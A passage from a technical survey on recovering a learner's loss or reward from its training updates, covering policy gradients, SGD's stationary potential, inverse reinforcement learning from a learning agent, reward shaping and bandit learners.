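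With a single parameter, this update passes the symmetry test. It is the gradient of −2p, and the discounted return is 2p − 1. An observer would find an objective that fits every update but is, up to a constant, the negative of the one the developers specified.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omit the outer discount, but only one of the original papers points this out, and two contain false statements about gradients. An October 2026 revision clarifies that the theorem doesn't cover the complete algorithms, some of which reuse old data or add entropy terms. The theorem also doesn't apply when γ = 1 or when episodes last a single step, because the update is then a true gradient.

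Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the eight, builds a temporary objective for each batch of data and follows its gradient while the batch stays fixed. An observer could therefore find that the Jacobian of the updates is symmetric when recomputing them on one batch, but asymmetric when collecting fresh data at each parameter setting.

### Where noisy gradient descent settles

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from random batches. Its average update is the gradient of the loss and passes the test, but the noise affects where a run spends its time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) argues that a potential determines where a long run settles, and that this potential generally differs from the loss.

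They modelled training as a continuous process that drifts down the loss while noise with covariance D pushes it around. Eventually the probability density ρ of finding the run at θ stops changing. They defined the potential Φ from this density:

ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−βΦ(θ)), where 1/β is the learning rate divided by twice the batch size.

Comparing the drift that would produce this density with the actual drift leaves a remainder j:

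−∇L = −D∇Φ + (1/β)∇·D + j.

The middle term corrects for noise that varies from place to place. Chaudhari and Soatto assumed that j has no sources or sinks, so it moves the parameters along paths of constant density. This is an extra assumption, because a steady density guarantees only that the product jρ has no sources or sinks. They then proved that Φ equals L only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point.

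If the loss is ½(x² + 4y²) and the noise has four times as much variance along y as along x, the stronger noise exactly offsets the steeper slope. The run then strays equally far in both directions, and Φ is ½(x² + y²). Averaging the updates at each point would recover the true loss, an elongated bowl, but an observer who inferred the loss from where the run spends its time would get a round one. Krishnamurthy and Yin's observer avoids this error by adding its own noise, equally strong in every direction.

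In small image classifiers, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise was extremely uneven. The rank of its covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of parameters, so almost all directions had practically no noise. They also trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data. Its weights showed slow periodic components and stayed correlated over long intervals, which they took as evidence that SGD travels in closed loops. This evidence was indirect, because the periodic components were not sharp peaks and slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations.

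In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) confirmed part of this account. They derived explicit formulas for linear regression and found both a modified loss and circulating currents in the combined space of parameters and velocities. They then resumed training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and examined a plane where the loss curved about six times as sharply in one direction as in the other. The trajectory spread equally in both directions, as in the round-bowl example. It also rotated at different rates in different directions.

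Kunin and colleagues, however, disputed that the path of a training run forms closed loops. A run that combines rotations with no common period never returns to its starting point, so they expect its path to fill a surface. Their extension to neural networks assumes that the loss is quadratic near the end of training and that the noise is proportional to the loss's curvature. They acknowledge that both assumptions are strong simplifications.

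*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still cites both papers for the circulating currents. It adds that SGD can get stuck along flat directions of the loss. A run may then stay for a long time wherever it happened to stop, even though the loss is just as low elsewhere.

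## Recovering a reward when the learning algorithm is known

The methods that reconstruct a loss from many runs return a function of the parameters. For an RL run, that function is −J, and the rewards that make up J stay unknown. An observer who knows the learning algorithm can try to infer the rewards by working out which ones would have produced the observed changes in the policy.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem with a story. Bob watches Alice learn a Japanese board game. They share no language, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how her play improves. He can learn what to avoid from the bad moves she stops making, whereas an expert would mostly show him good moves.

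### Inverting a policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. Starting from a policy π₁, it evaluates every action. The soft action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward it expects from taking a in s and following π₁ afterwards, plus the entropy bonuses it expects along the way. The learner then switches to the policy

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)),

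where 1/β is the weight of the entropy bonus. It evaluates π₂ in the same way to get π₃, and so on.

To invert the step, take logarithms:

(1/β) log π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s sum to 1. Potential shaping also subtracts a function of the state from every action value. Jacq and colleagues prove that it does so for the soft action values of any policy, not just an optimal one. The left-hand side is therefore the soft action value of π₁ under a shaped version of the true reward, with Z as the potential. Removing the part of this value that comes from later steps leaves the shaped reward:

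r̄(s, a) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + (γ/β) E[D(s')].

Here D(s') is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π₁/π₂) over actions drawn from π₁ in s'. It measures how much the improvement changed the policy there. To use the formula, the observer must know both policies, the transition dynamics, γ and β.

Take the two-state world with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and a learner that starts by choosing at random:

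| Step | True reward | Probability under π₁ | Probability under π₂ | Recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.92 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | −1.64 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The recovered reward is the true reward plus a shaping term with potentials Φ(A) = 9.21 and Φ(B) = 9.92. For staying in B, for example, the shaping term is 0.9 × 9.92 − 9.92 = −0.99, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0.01.

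A learner with the recovered reward would have moved from π₁ to the same π₂, and then through the same policies for the rest of the run. Each further step gives the observer a reward with a different potential but from the same equivalence class. Once the learner converges, π₁ and π₂ are equal, D is zero, and the formula becomes (1/β) log π, which is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when every state has value zero. So with exact policies, watching the entire run identifies no more about the reward than the final policy alone.

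An observer can still narrow the class by assuming a state-only reward. Jacq and colleagues look for a state-only reward and a potential that add up to r̄. In a small deterministic grid world, this recovered the true reward up to a small constant.

They also scored each reward recovered in that grid world by training a new agent on it and measuring the agent's return, with entropy bonuses, under the true reward. The learner's random first policy scored −19.7, and one exact improvement raised this to 0.72. The observer recovered a reward from those two policies alone, and an agent trained on it scored 5.68, the highest possible. The score is a good test of whether the reward is useful, but it can't detect shaping, because every reward in the class has the same optimal policy.

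### Learners that the formula does not fit

In practice the observer has samples of behaviour, not exact policies, and may be wrong about the algorithm. Jacq and colleagues tested both problems in the same grid world. After each update, the observer saw 1,000 state–action pairs and estimated the policy from them. It then fitted one reward to all the improvements, with a separate potential for each. It always assumed soft policy improvements, whatever the learner was doing:

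| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer also assumed that the entropy bonus had weight 0.7, when the true weight was 0.3. In the formula, this mistake only multiplies the recovered reward by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The random steps come from no learning algorithm at all, yet the observer still beat that learner on average. (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies learners about whom the observer knows even less.)

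With Q-learning, the observer did slightly worse than the learner, though the difference was well within the spread over ten runs. A likely reason is that the formula treats the value estimates a Q-learner acts on as exact, but early in training they may be far from the true values of its current policy.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim to recover the learner's estimates of the rewards. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between several actions, called arms, with no states. Their learner keeps an estimate μ of each arm's average reward and a measure σ of its uncertainty, and chooses an arm with probability v((μ − κ)/σ). The function v is increasing and known to the observer, and κ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The uncertainties σ don't depend on the rewards, so the observer can compute them from the learner's past choices, its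 starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. If the observer also knows the choice probabilities, it can apply the inverse of v to each arm's probability and multiply by that arm's σ, which gives μ − κ. Subtracting one arm's result from another's cancels κ and gives the exact difference between the learner's current estimates for the two arms, though those estimates may differ from the arms' true average rewards.

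The inversion becomes unstable as the learner settles on one arm. Suppose there are two arms with σ = 1, and v is the cumulative normal distribution. If the learner picks the better arm with probability 0.5, the inferred gap between the arms is 0, and at 0.509 it is about 0.05. At 0.99 the gap is 4.7, and at 0.999 it is 6.2. An error of 0.009 in the estimated probability can therefore change the inferred gap about thirty times as much late in learning as it does early on. Petriconi and colleagues restrict their method to rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

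*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) shows how precise the observer must be when there are states as well. If the recovered reward predicts the log-probability of every action in the learner's next policy to within δ, it is within δ(1 + γ)/β of some shaped version of the true reward. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19. But a log-probability error of 0.1 means knowing each probability to within about 10% of its value. That takes about 100 visits to a state for an action the learner takes half the time there, and about 10,000 visits for an action it takes 1% of the time.

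The main purpose of that paper is to extend the method to several agents that learn at once. To analyse one agent's improvement, the observer treats the other agents' current policies as part of the environment. This recovers the agent's reward averaged over the others' actions, again only up to shaping. In a 3 × 3 grid with two agents, the recovered rewards had average correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 with the true ones in two versions of the task. Correlation is a poor measure here, because no observer of behaviour could tell the original and shaped rewards in the two-state world apart, yet their correlation is only 0.02.

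In their hardest tests, Jacq and colleagues used simulated robots that learned with PPO, and scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer began by copying the learner's last policy and then trained on the recovered reward. It scored 1.54 on a reaching task, 1.40 with HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 1.53 with Ant, a four-legged one, so training on the recovered reward improved on imitation alone. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first observed policy. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

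### Learners that follow the policy gradient

Policy-gradient learners adjust their parameters a little at a time rather than computing a whole new policy at each step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) introduces LOGEL, a method for inferring such a learner's reward by observing it learn. LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has crashed, with unknown weights ω.

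Let ψ(θ) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features under the policy π_θ. Then J(θ) is the sum of these totals multiplied by their weights, and a policy-gradient step at time t is

Δ_t = α_t ∇ψ_t ω.

The matrix ∇ψ_t has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so the observer can estimate it from trajectories. What remains is a linear equation for ω at each step. LOGEL chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error over all steps:

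ω̂ = (Σ α_t² ∇ψ_tᵀ∇ψ_t)⁻¹ (Σ α_t ∇ψ_tᵀ Δ_t).

The inverse exists only if the combined matrices have full rank, meaning that any change to the weights would change at least one observed update.

Potential shaping breaks this condition. It lowers the return of every trajectory by Φ(s₀), so it lowers J by the average of Φ(s₀) over starting states. Training doesn't affect where episodes start, so this average is the same for every θ, and the gradient of J doesn't change. If some combination of features amounts to shaping, adding it to the reward doesn't change any exact update, so the matrix in the formula is singular no matter how many steps are included.

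The smallest example is an episode with one decision between two actions, a₁ and a₂. The single parameter θ is the log-odds of a₁, both actions start with probability ½, and each has its own feature. The gradient ∇ψ is (0.25, −0.25), so with α = 0.1 the update is 0.025(ω₁ − ω₂). Weights of 1 and 0 give the same update, 0.025, as weights of 4 and 3. Dropping the feature for a₂ makes the answer unique, ω₁ = 1, but only because it sets the reward for a₂ to zero, as economists do with an anchor action.

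The same thing happens in larger environments. Suppose the reward has a separate weight for each pair of n states and k actions, and the policy can be anything. If a change to the weights never affects the gradient, it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. If that change were the whole reward, every policy would be optimal, so all actions in a reachable state s would have the same value V(s). The reward for each action would then be V(s) − γE[V(s')], which is shaping with Φ = −V. If the learner can reach every state, the exact updates therefore leave n of the nk weights undetermined, the same number that Cao and colleagues' observer cannot determine from a fixed policy. LOGEL gives a unique reward when its features rule out these changes, so the uniqueness comes from the choice of features rather than from watching the agent learn.

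Ramponi and colleagues' grid world seems to have this problem. It has five areas with one feature each, and the true weights are −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The agent is always in exactly one area, so the features sum to 1. Adding the same number to all five weights therefore adds a constant reward to every step, which is shaping in a task that restarts at the goal and never ends. The exact matrix should then be singular, yet the paper reports that LOGEL recovered the weights.

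The choice of weights may partly explain this. For nearly singular cases, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights. A slight penalty would select the version of the true weights shifted to average zero, −2.6, −0.6, −4.6, 7.4 and 0.4. The true weights average −0.4, so the shift is small, and the two lists are only 0.10 apart when scaled to length 1, as in the paper's comparison. If all five true weights had been 10 higher, the updates would have been the same on average, but the recovered weights would have looked badly wrong.

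The paper's error bound assumes that the problem is absent. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, it is

|ω̂ − ω| ≤ (M/λ) √(dq/n) (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)),

for d policy parameters, q features, m learning steps and n trajectories per step. M limits the size of the gradients, and λ is a positive lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix. Watching more steps shrinks only the first term in the last bracket, so the bound approaches zero only if the observer also sees more trajectories per step. In the grid world, the remaining error did not seem to matter. LOGEL did well with many trajectories from one step, and also with five trajectories from each of several steps. But if a combination of features amounts to shaping, better data bring the estimated matrix closer to the exact, singular one. Then λ shrinks towards zero, and the bound guarantees nothing.

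Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the 2019 method on four learners in the grid world. LOGEL recovered useful weights for all four, including a Q-learner and two entropy-regularised learners that don't follow the policy gradient. The 2019 method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more steps for Q-learning and soft value iteration. On the simulated robots, LOGEL found a good reward for Hopper, where the 2019 method failed. LOGEL's reward for the reaching task also worked but led to slower learning.

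In the robot tests, the methods differ in how they represent the reward as well as in their update models. For Hopper, LOGEL had to weight only two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the 2019 method had to learn a neural network. Telling the observer that the reward concerns distance and effort rules out most of the errors the observer could make.

### Unknown step sizes and hidden parameters

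If the observer doesn't know the step sizes α_t, LOGEL estimates them together with the reward weights ω. It fixes one set, solves for the other, and repeats until neither changes. Each update depends only on the product α_tω, so the scale of the reward can't be recovered, just as the scale of a loss can't be recovered when the learning rate is unknown. The sign of the reward can be recovered only because LOGEL requires each α_t to be positive.

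The observer may not see the parameters either. In that case, LOGEL fits a policy to the behaviour from each stage of training and uses the differences between the fitted parameters as updates. In a preliminary driving test, the learner made ten updates to a set of rules for crossing a junction. The true weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.9980 for crashing, 0.0017 for time, 0.0003 for jerky movement and 0 for slowing down harshly. LOGEL estimated 0.9424, 0.0401, 0.0174 and 0. Crashing has by far the largest weight in both sets, and Ramponi and colleagues call them quite similar. But a crash is penalised as much as about 590 time steps under the true weights and only about 24 under the estimates. A driver trained on the estimates might take risks that the original learner would avoid.

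In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) fit a neural network as the reward, which removes the need to choose features. Their observer sees only trajectories but knows the learning rate and the update rule. A single trajectory is too short to reveal a policy, so the observer groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and fits one policy to each bundle. Larger bundles provide more data but mix policies from different moments of training.

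One experiment used 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15 from a 7 × 7 grid. An agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner. The result fell to 46.9 when the observer guessed the architecture wrong, giving its copy of the policy 32 hidden units when the learner's had 16. The recovered rewards were least certain for states the learner seldom visited.

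The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the paper's settings, the bound on the error in the fitted policies is uninformative unless the policy changes by less than about 0.00002 from one episode to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The update rule, as the paper writes it, is also unusual because each action gets credit only for the next step's reward, not for the whole return that follows. Under that rule, the γΦ(s') part of a shaping term would affect even the average update, so the observer's problem is easier than with an ordinary policy gradient.

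### What a single noisy update reveals

Exact gradients hide shaping, but RL runs normally estimate their gradients from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, runs an episode and changes the parameters by

α Σ_t γᵗ G_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t),

where G_t is the return from step t onwards. The telescoping sum works from any step of the episode, so shaping replaces G_t with G_t − Φ(s_t).

RL practitioners often subtract a function of the state, called a baseline, from the return. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) credits the idea to Williams in 1992. A baseline changes individual updates, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it leaves the average update unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the updates by centring the returns around what the learner expected.

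A potential can act as a good baseline or a bad one. In the example with one decision, let a₁ earn 1 and a₂ earn 0, and give the starting state a potential of 3. The shaped rewards are −2 and −3. With α = 0.1 and both probabilities at ½, the updates are:

| Learner | If it tries a₁ | If it tries a₂ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, original reward | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| REINFORCE, shaped reward | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
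| Either reward, with a perfect baseline | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Under the shaped reward, trying the better action lowers its probability, and the learner improves only because trying the worse action raises the better one's probability by more. The updates vary five times as much as under the original reward. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that in a problem like this, a positive potential increases the variance whenever it is more than twice the reward of every action. This can easily happen if designers use the value of an excellent policy as the potential while the learner still performs poorly.

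An observer who knows which action the learner tried can calculate the reward from one such update. In the shaped case, dividing −0.10 by α∇log π = 0.05 gives −2. For a longer episode, the update is a sum of the vectors ∇log π(a_t | s_t), each multiplied by a discounted return G_t. If these vectors are linearly independent, which is plausible for a large network and a short episode, only one list of returns produces the update. The observer can then compute each reward as G_t − γG_{t+1}. A single noisy update can therefore be enough to recover rewards that the average update does not determine at any parameter setting.

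This requires the actions as well as the updates, because a potential of −2 with the two actions swapped would also produce updates of −0.10 and 0.15. The observer also needs individual updates, but a checkpoint usually comes after many updates, each averaged over a large batch. With 10,000 episodes in a batch, the update typically differs from its mean of 0.025 by only 0.00025 under the original reward and 0.00125 under the shaped one. Without a record of the episodes, the observer can't easily distinguish that difference from other noise.

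The same reasoning applies to LOGEL. If the observer estimates ∇ψ from the episodes the learner trained on, using the learner's own formula, the noise in the matrix matches the noise in the update, and the observer can detect directions that amount to shaping. If the observer uses fresh episodes from the same policy, the two noise terms are unrelated and this information is lost.

Many learners remove it themselves by training a critic, a second model that estimates V(s) and serves as the baseline. Under shaping, both Q(s, a) and V(s) fall by Φ(s), so the advantage Q − V stays the same. This holds even for the noisy estimate from a single step. With a perfect critic for the shaped reward, V' = V − Φ, and

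r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV'(s') − V'(s) = r + γV(s') − V(s).

Each update is then identical under both rewards, as in the last row of the table. Soft policy improvement evaluates its current policy exactly, so its updates hide shaping for the same reason.

Language models are often trained by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question, which has a similar effect. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one question changes neither the average update nor any individual update, because the constant cancels when the answers are compared.

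A real critic is imperfect, particularly at the start of training. If it starts at zero under both rewards, its early errors differ by the shaping term, so the updates differ too. An observer could use this difference to tell the rewards apart, but only if they knew the critic's initial values.

### Q-learning and its starting values

Q-learning shows exactly how starting values and shaping can stand in for each other. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimated action values. After taking a in s, receiving r and arriving in s', it changes the entry Q(s, a) by

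α[r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)].

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaped rewards and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If they have the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout training.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the second table is still Φ(s) above the first. Compared with the first learner, the second has an extra γΦ(s') in its estimate of the future and an extra Φ(s) in the entry it subtracts. The difference is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which the first learner receives as its shaping reward. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the tables remain Φ(s) apart.

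In the two-state world with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, suppose the first learner's table starts at zero everywhere. When this learner moves from A to B, it receives 9, so its error is 9. The second learner receives 0 for the move, but its table starts with 10 for B, so its error is also 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If both then stay in B, both have an error of 0, which for the second learner is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10. An observer who saw only the resulting changes could not tell whether the learner was rewarded for reaching B or had started with a high value for B.

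Wiewiora shows that the two learners also choose their next action with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between action values in the current state. This covers always taking the action with the highest estimated value, doing so except for occasional random actions, and Boltzmann choice.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the requirement of identical experiences unrealistically strict. Two separate runs will indeed diverge by chance, but even a complete record of many runs would not let an observer tell the learners apart. Both have the same action probabilities after every possible history, so any given course of training is equally likely for either one.

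An observer who knows the starting table can resolve the ambiguity by adding up the changes to get the whole table at any moment, then solving the update for r. This gives the reward the learner received, including any shaping. Knowing the starting table also helps an observer who sees only behaviour, because the two rewards can lead to very different courses of learning from the same table. Wiewiora cites results showing that, in deterministic tasks with a goal, the time to first reach the goal is polynomial in the size of the problem with optimistic starting values but can be exponential with pessimistic ones. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the benefit of shaping in a 25 × 25 grid depended heavily on the starting values.

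Wiewiora's result also covers several other TD methods, but it was proved for learners that store their values in a table. The argument still works for a neural network if the second learner adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, since this changes neither the errors nor the gradients. Without that term, as in an ordinary network, different starting parameters could produce the same initial values, but the gradients would generally differ and the two runs would diverge. An observer of a deep Q-learner therefore needs the network's initial parameters, which a checkpoint saved before the first update would supply.

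## When the learning algorithm is only partly known or unknown

Every inversion so far assumed a particular learning algorithm. An observer may know much less about a run, perhaps only that the learner improved. That can be enough to identify the learner's best action, but usually not the size of its rewards.

### What exploration reveals

Bandits are the easiest setting for this question because they have only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant to every reward. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) study how well an observer can estimate each arm's average reward from one learner's choices, without seeing any rewards. The observer can learn about arms other than the best one from the learner's exploration, since many learners give up sooner on a worse arm.

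Exploring costs reward. Let Δ_i be the gap between the best arm's average reward and arm i's, and let n_i be the number of times the learner pulls arm i. The regret of a run of T rounds is the reward the learner gives up by not pulling the best arm throughout. Its expected value is

Σ_i Δ_i E[n_i].

A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

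Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's precision. Take any problem in which rewards are 0 or 1 and the averages lie between ¼ and ¾, and any arm i except the best. There is then a second problem such that, whatever method the observer uses, the expected error in arm i's average reward is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√E[n_i], 1)

in one of the two problems. This holds even if the observer knows the algorithm and the best arm's average reward. Someone who saw all n rewards from an arm could estimate its average only to within about 1/√n, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than that person.

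A learner with low regret rarely pulls bad arms, so its choices reveal less about the rewards. With two arms and a fixed gap Δ between their mean rewards, halving the smallest possible estimation error requires four times the regret. Good learners pull the bad arm only about (log T)/Δ² times in T rounds. Lengthening a run from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles log T, which lowers the smallest possible error by only about 30%.

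Guo and colleagues found estimators that come close to this limit for two standard algorithms. One of these, successive arm elimination, pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average falls behind the leader's by twice a confidence width. In a run of T rounds, this width is √(2 log T/n) after n pulls of each arm. An arm's gap must therefore be about twice the width when the arm disappears from the record. In a run of 10,000 rounds, an arm that disappears after 295 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.5, and one that disappears after 1,180 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.25.

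The other algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), always pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width. Around the last time the learner switches from arm i back to the best arm, the two arms' sums are nearly equal, so the difference between their widths approximates the gap between their average rewards. In simulations with two arms, the squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the regret. Guo and colleagues also treated protocols for charging batteries as arms, with battery lifetime as the reward. Their estimate for one protocol was more accurate in the temperature range where lifetimes ran from 901 to 962 than in the range where lifetimes ran from 573 to 1,208, because a learner needs more pulls to separate similar arms.

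Both estimators require knowing the algorithm. If the observer knows its form but not the constant in the confidence width, the gaps are identifiable only up to a common scale, just as a loss is identifiable only up to scale when the learning rate is unknown. If the observer knows only that regret is low, even the relative sizes of the gaps may not be identifiable. For example, explore-then-commit is a no-regret algorithm that pulls arms at random for about T^⅔ rounds and then stays with the arm that did best. Because its exploration follows a fixed schedule, its choices reveal which arm did best but not by how much. Estimating the rewards therefore requires suboptimal choices that depend on the rewards.

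A person who learns poorly can still reveal every reward they receive. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person with a bandit problem. The person requests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the person follows "win-stay-lose-shift", requesting the same arm again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. Alone, this person never stops pulling bad arms. But each request reveals exactly what the last reward was, so the robot can run the best bandit algorithm as if it had seen the rewards itself. Over 50 rounds with four arms, the pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone.

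Petriconi and colleagues only partly relax the assumption that the algorithm is known. They compare the actual learner with a reference learner that has the same history. The error in the inferred gaps is small if the two learners have similar choice probabilities and similar estimated gaps. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. It updates its estimates exactly as the reference learner does, so only the choice probabilities differ. In a simulation where the observer inverted one learner with the formula for another, the error stayed bounded but did not vanish.

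The observer still has to estimate the choice probabilities. Petriconi and colleagues' simplest method does this by counting choices within each batch, which requires a learner that updates only between batches. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 rounds, their bound puts every estimated probability within about 0.064 of its true value, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough only for arms the learner pulls often.

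### When low regret is the only assumption

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell assume only that the learner is no-regret. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer must guess the reward function after every round.

An observer who only wants to find the best action can assign a reward of 1 to the action the learner has just taken and 0 to all others. Maximizing this guessed reward means copying the learner one round late, so the observer's total regret exceeds the learner's by at most 1, which comes from the observer's first action, chosen before there is anything to copy. Since the learner's average regret goes to zero, so does the observer's. With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the extra regret is at most the number of states.

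Recovering the reward itself is impossible in general. Suppose there are three actions and the learner always takes the first. It has zero regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). These are 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so any guess is at least 0.41 from one of them. The observer sees the same choices in both cases and so makes the same guesses. In at least one case, the total error over T rounds is therefore at least 0.41T, however long the observer watches.

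The explore-then-commit learner has low regret on every bandit problem, unlike the learner above, which would do badly if the second action were the best and so arguably is not learning. Whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0.5, 0.5), explore-then-commit explores at random for the same number of rounds and then almost certainly commits to the first action.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates approach the true rewards while β stays fixed. The table gives their results. These are the same with one state or several, except that with several, action values replace rewards.

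| Learner | Find the best action | Match the Boltzmann policy for the true reward | Recover the reward, given its sum over actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann, with improving estimates | Open | Open | Possible |

The observer recovers the Boltzmann learner's reward by counting how often the learner takes each action and taking the logarithms of those counts. This method relies on the learner's mistakes, which never stop, so the learner is no-regret only if all actions are equally good.

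With a single state, the result in the last column also gives some guarantee for the two open cases once the learner has tried every action. If every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2ε, and the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and true rewards are close as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a better rate that does not get worse when the learner takes some actions very rarely.

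Low regret is more informative when the observer already knows most of the payoff. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study advertisers who bid repeatedly for places beside search results. They assume only that an advertiser's regret is at most some ε, whatever learning algorithm the advertiser uses. For each value v that the advertiser might place on what it is buying, they check whether its bids would keep its regret within ε.

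Suppose an advertiser's bids bring an average of 0.5 clicks per auction at a cost of $0.50. A higher fixed bid would have brought 0.7 clicks for $0.90, and a lower one 0.3 clicks for $0.20. The higher bid would have been better by 0.2v − 0.4 per auction, and the lower one by 0.3 − 0.2v. If neither may exceed ε, then

1.5 − 5ε ≤ v ≤ 2 + 5ε.

If the bidder's average regret ε is zero, the value of a click v is between $1.50 and $2.00. If ε can be as high as $0.10, v is between $1.00 and $2.50. Each alternative bid adds one linear inequality in v and ε, so the pairs (v, ε) that fit the observed bids form a convex set, as Nekipelov and colleagues prove for these auctions. The method works because v is the only part of the payoff that the auction's rules don't determine. An observer of a training run could reason the same way if they had narrowed the loss to a known formula with one unknown coefficient.

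### Learners whose choices depend on context

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features of each action before it chooses. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these features, with weights the learner has to discover. Here too, most methods assume something about how the learner learns. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies what a single run of a known algorithm reveals about the reward. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights from the whole history of a novice that updates in batches.

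*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) addresses how the learner's beliefs changed as well as what the true weights are. Its main example is donor liver allocation, where policymakers may want to check whether a new guideline changed which features doctors consider important. One of its two methods assumes that doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly, which is closer to the case where the learning algorithm is unknown.

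In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) do not model the learning process. Their observer discards the early rounds, when the learner is mostly exploring, and fits weights that reproduce the later choices. They assume only that, after the discarded rounds, the learner chooses the best action more than half the time in every context. If the learner's error rate in those later rounds is at most η, the bound on the observer's regret contains a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 for η = 0.1 and 5 for η = 0.4. The bound shrinks with the number of rounds N roughly as 1/√N, the same rate as for a standard learner that sees the rewards.

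The experiments used 200 actions, 50 features and up to 10,000 rounds of learning. The practical version of the method discarded N^0.9 of the N rounds, or about 4,000 in the longest runs. An observer who chose the best cut-off in hindsight estimated the direction of the weights about as accurately as the learner did.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the utility function is "entirely recoverable", but earlier state that many different weights could explain the same choices. The two statements differ because the proof that the regret shrinks at this rate assumes that the best action beats every other by at least some fixed margin in every context. Under that assumption, a small enough change to the weights never alters which action is best, so the exact weights cannot be identified from the best actions. In the experiments, the features were random and the margin could be arbitrarily small.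 Almost any change in the direction of the weights then alters some choice, so the direction can be recovered, but the proof no longer applies. The overall scale of the weights is unknown in both cases.

### When the update rule is unknown

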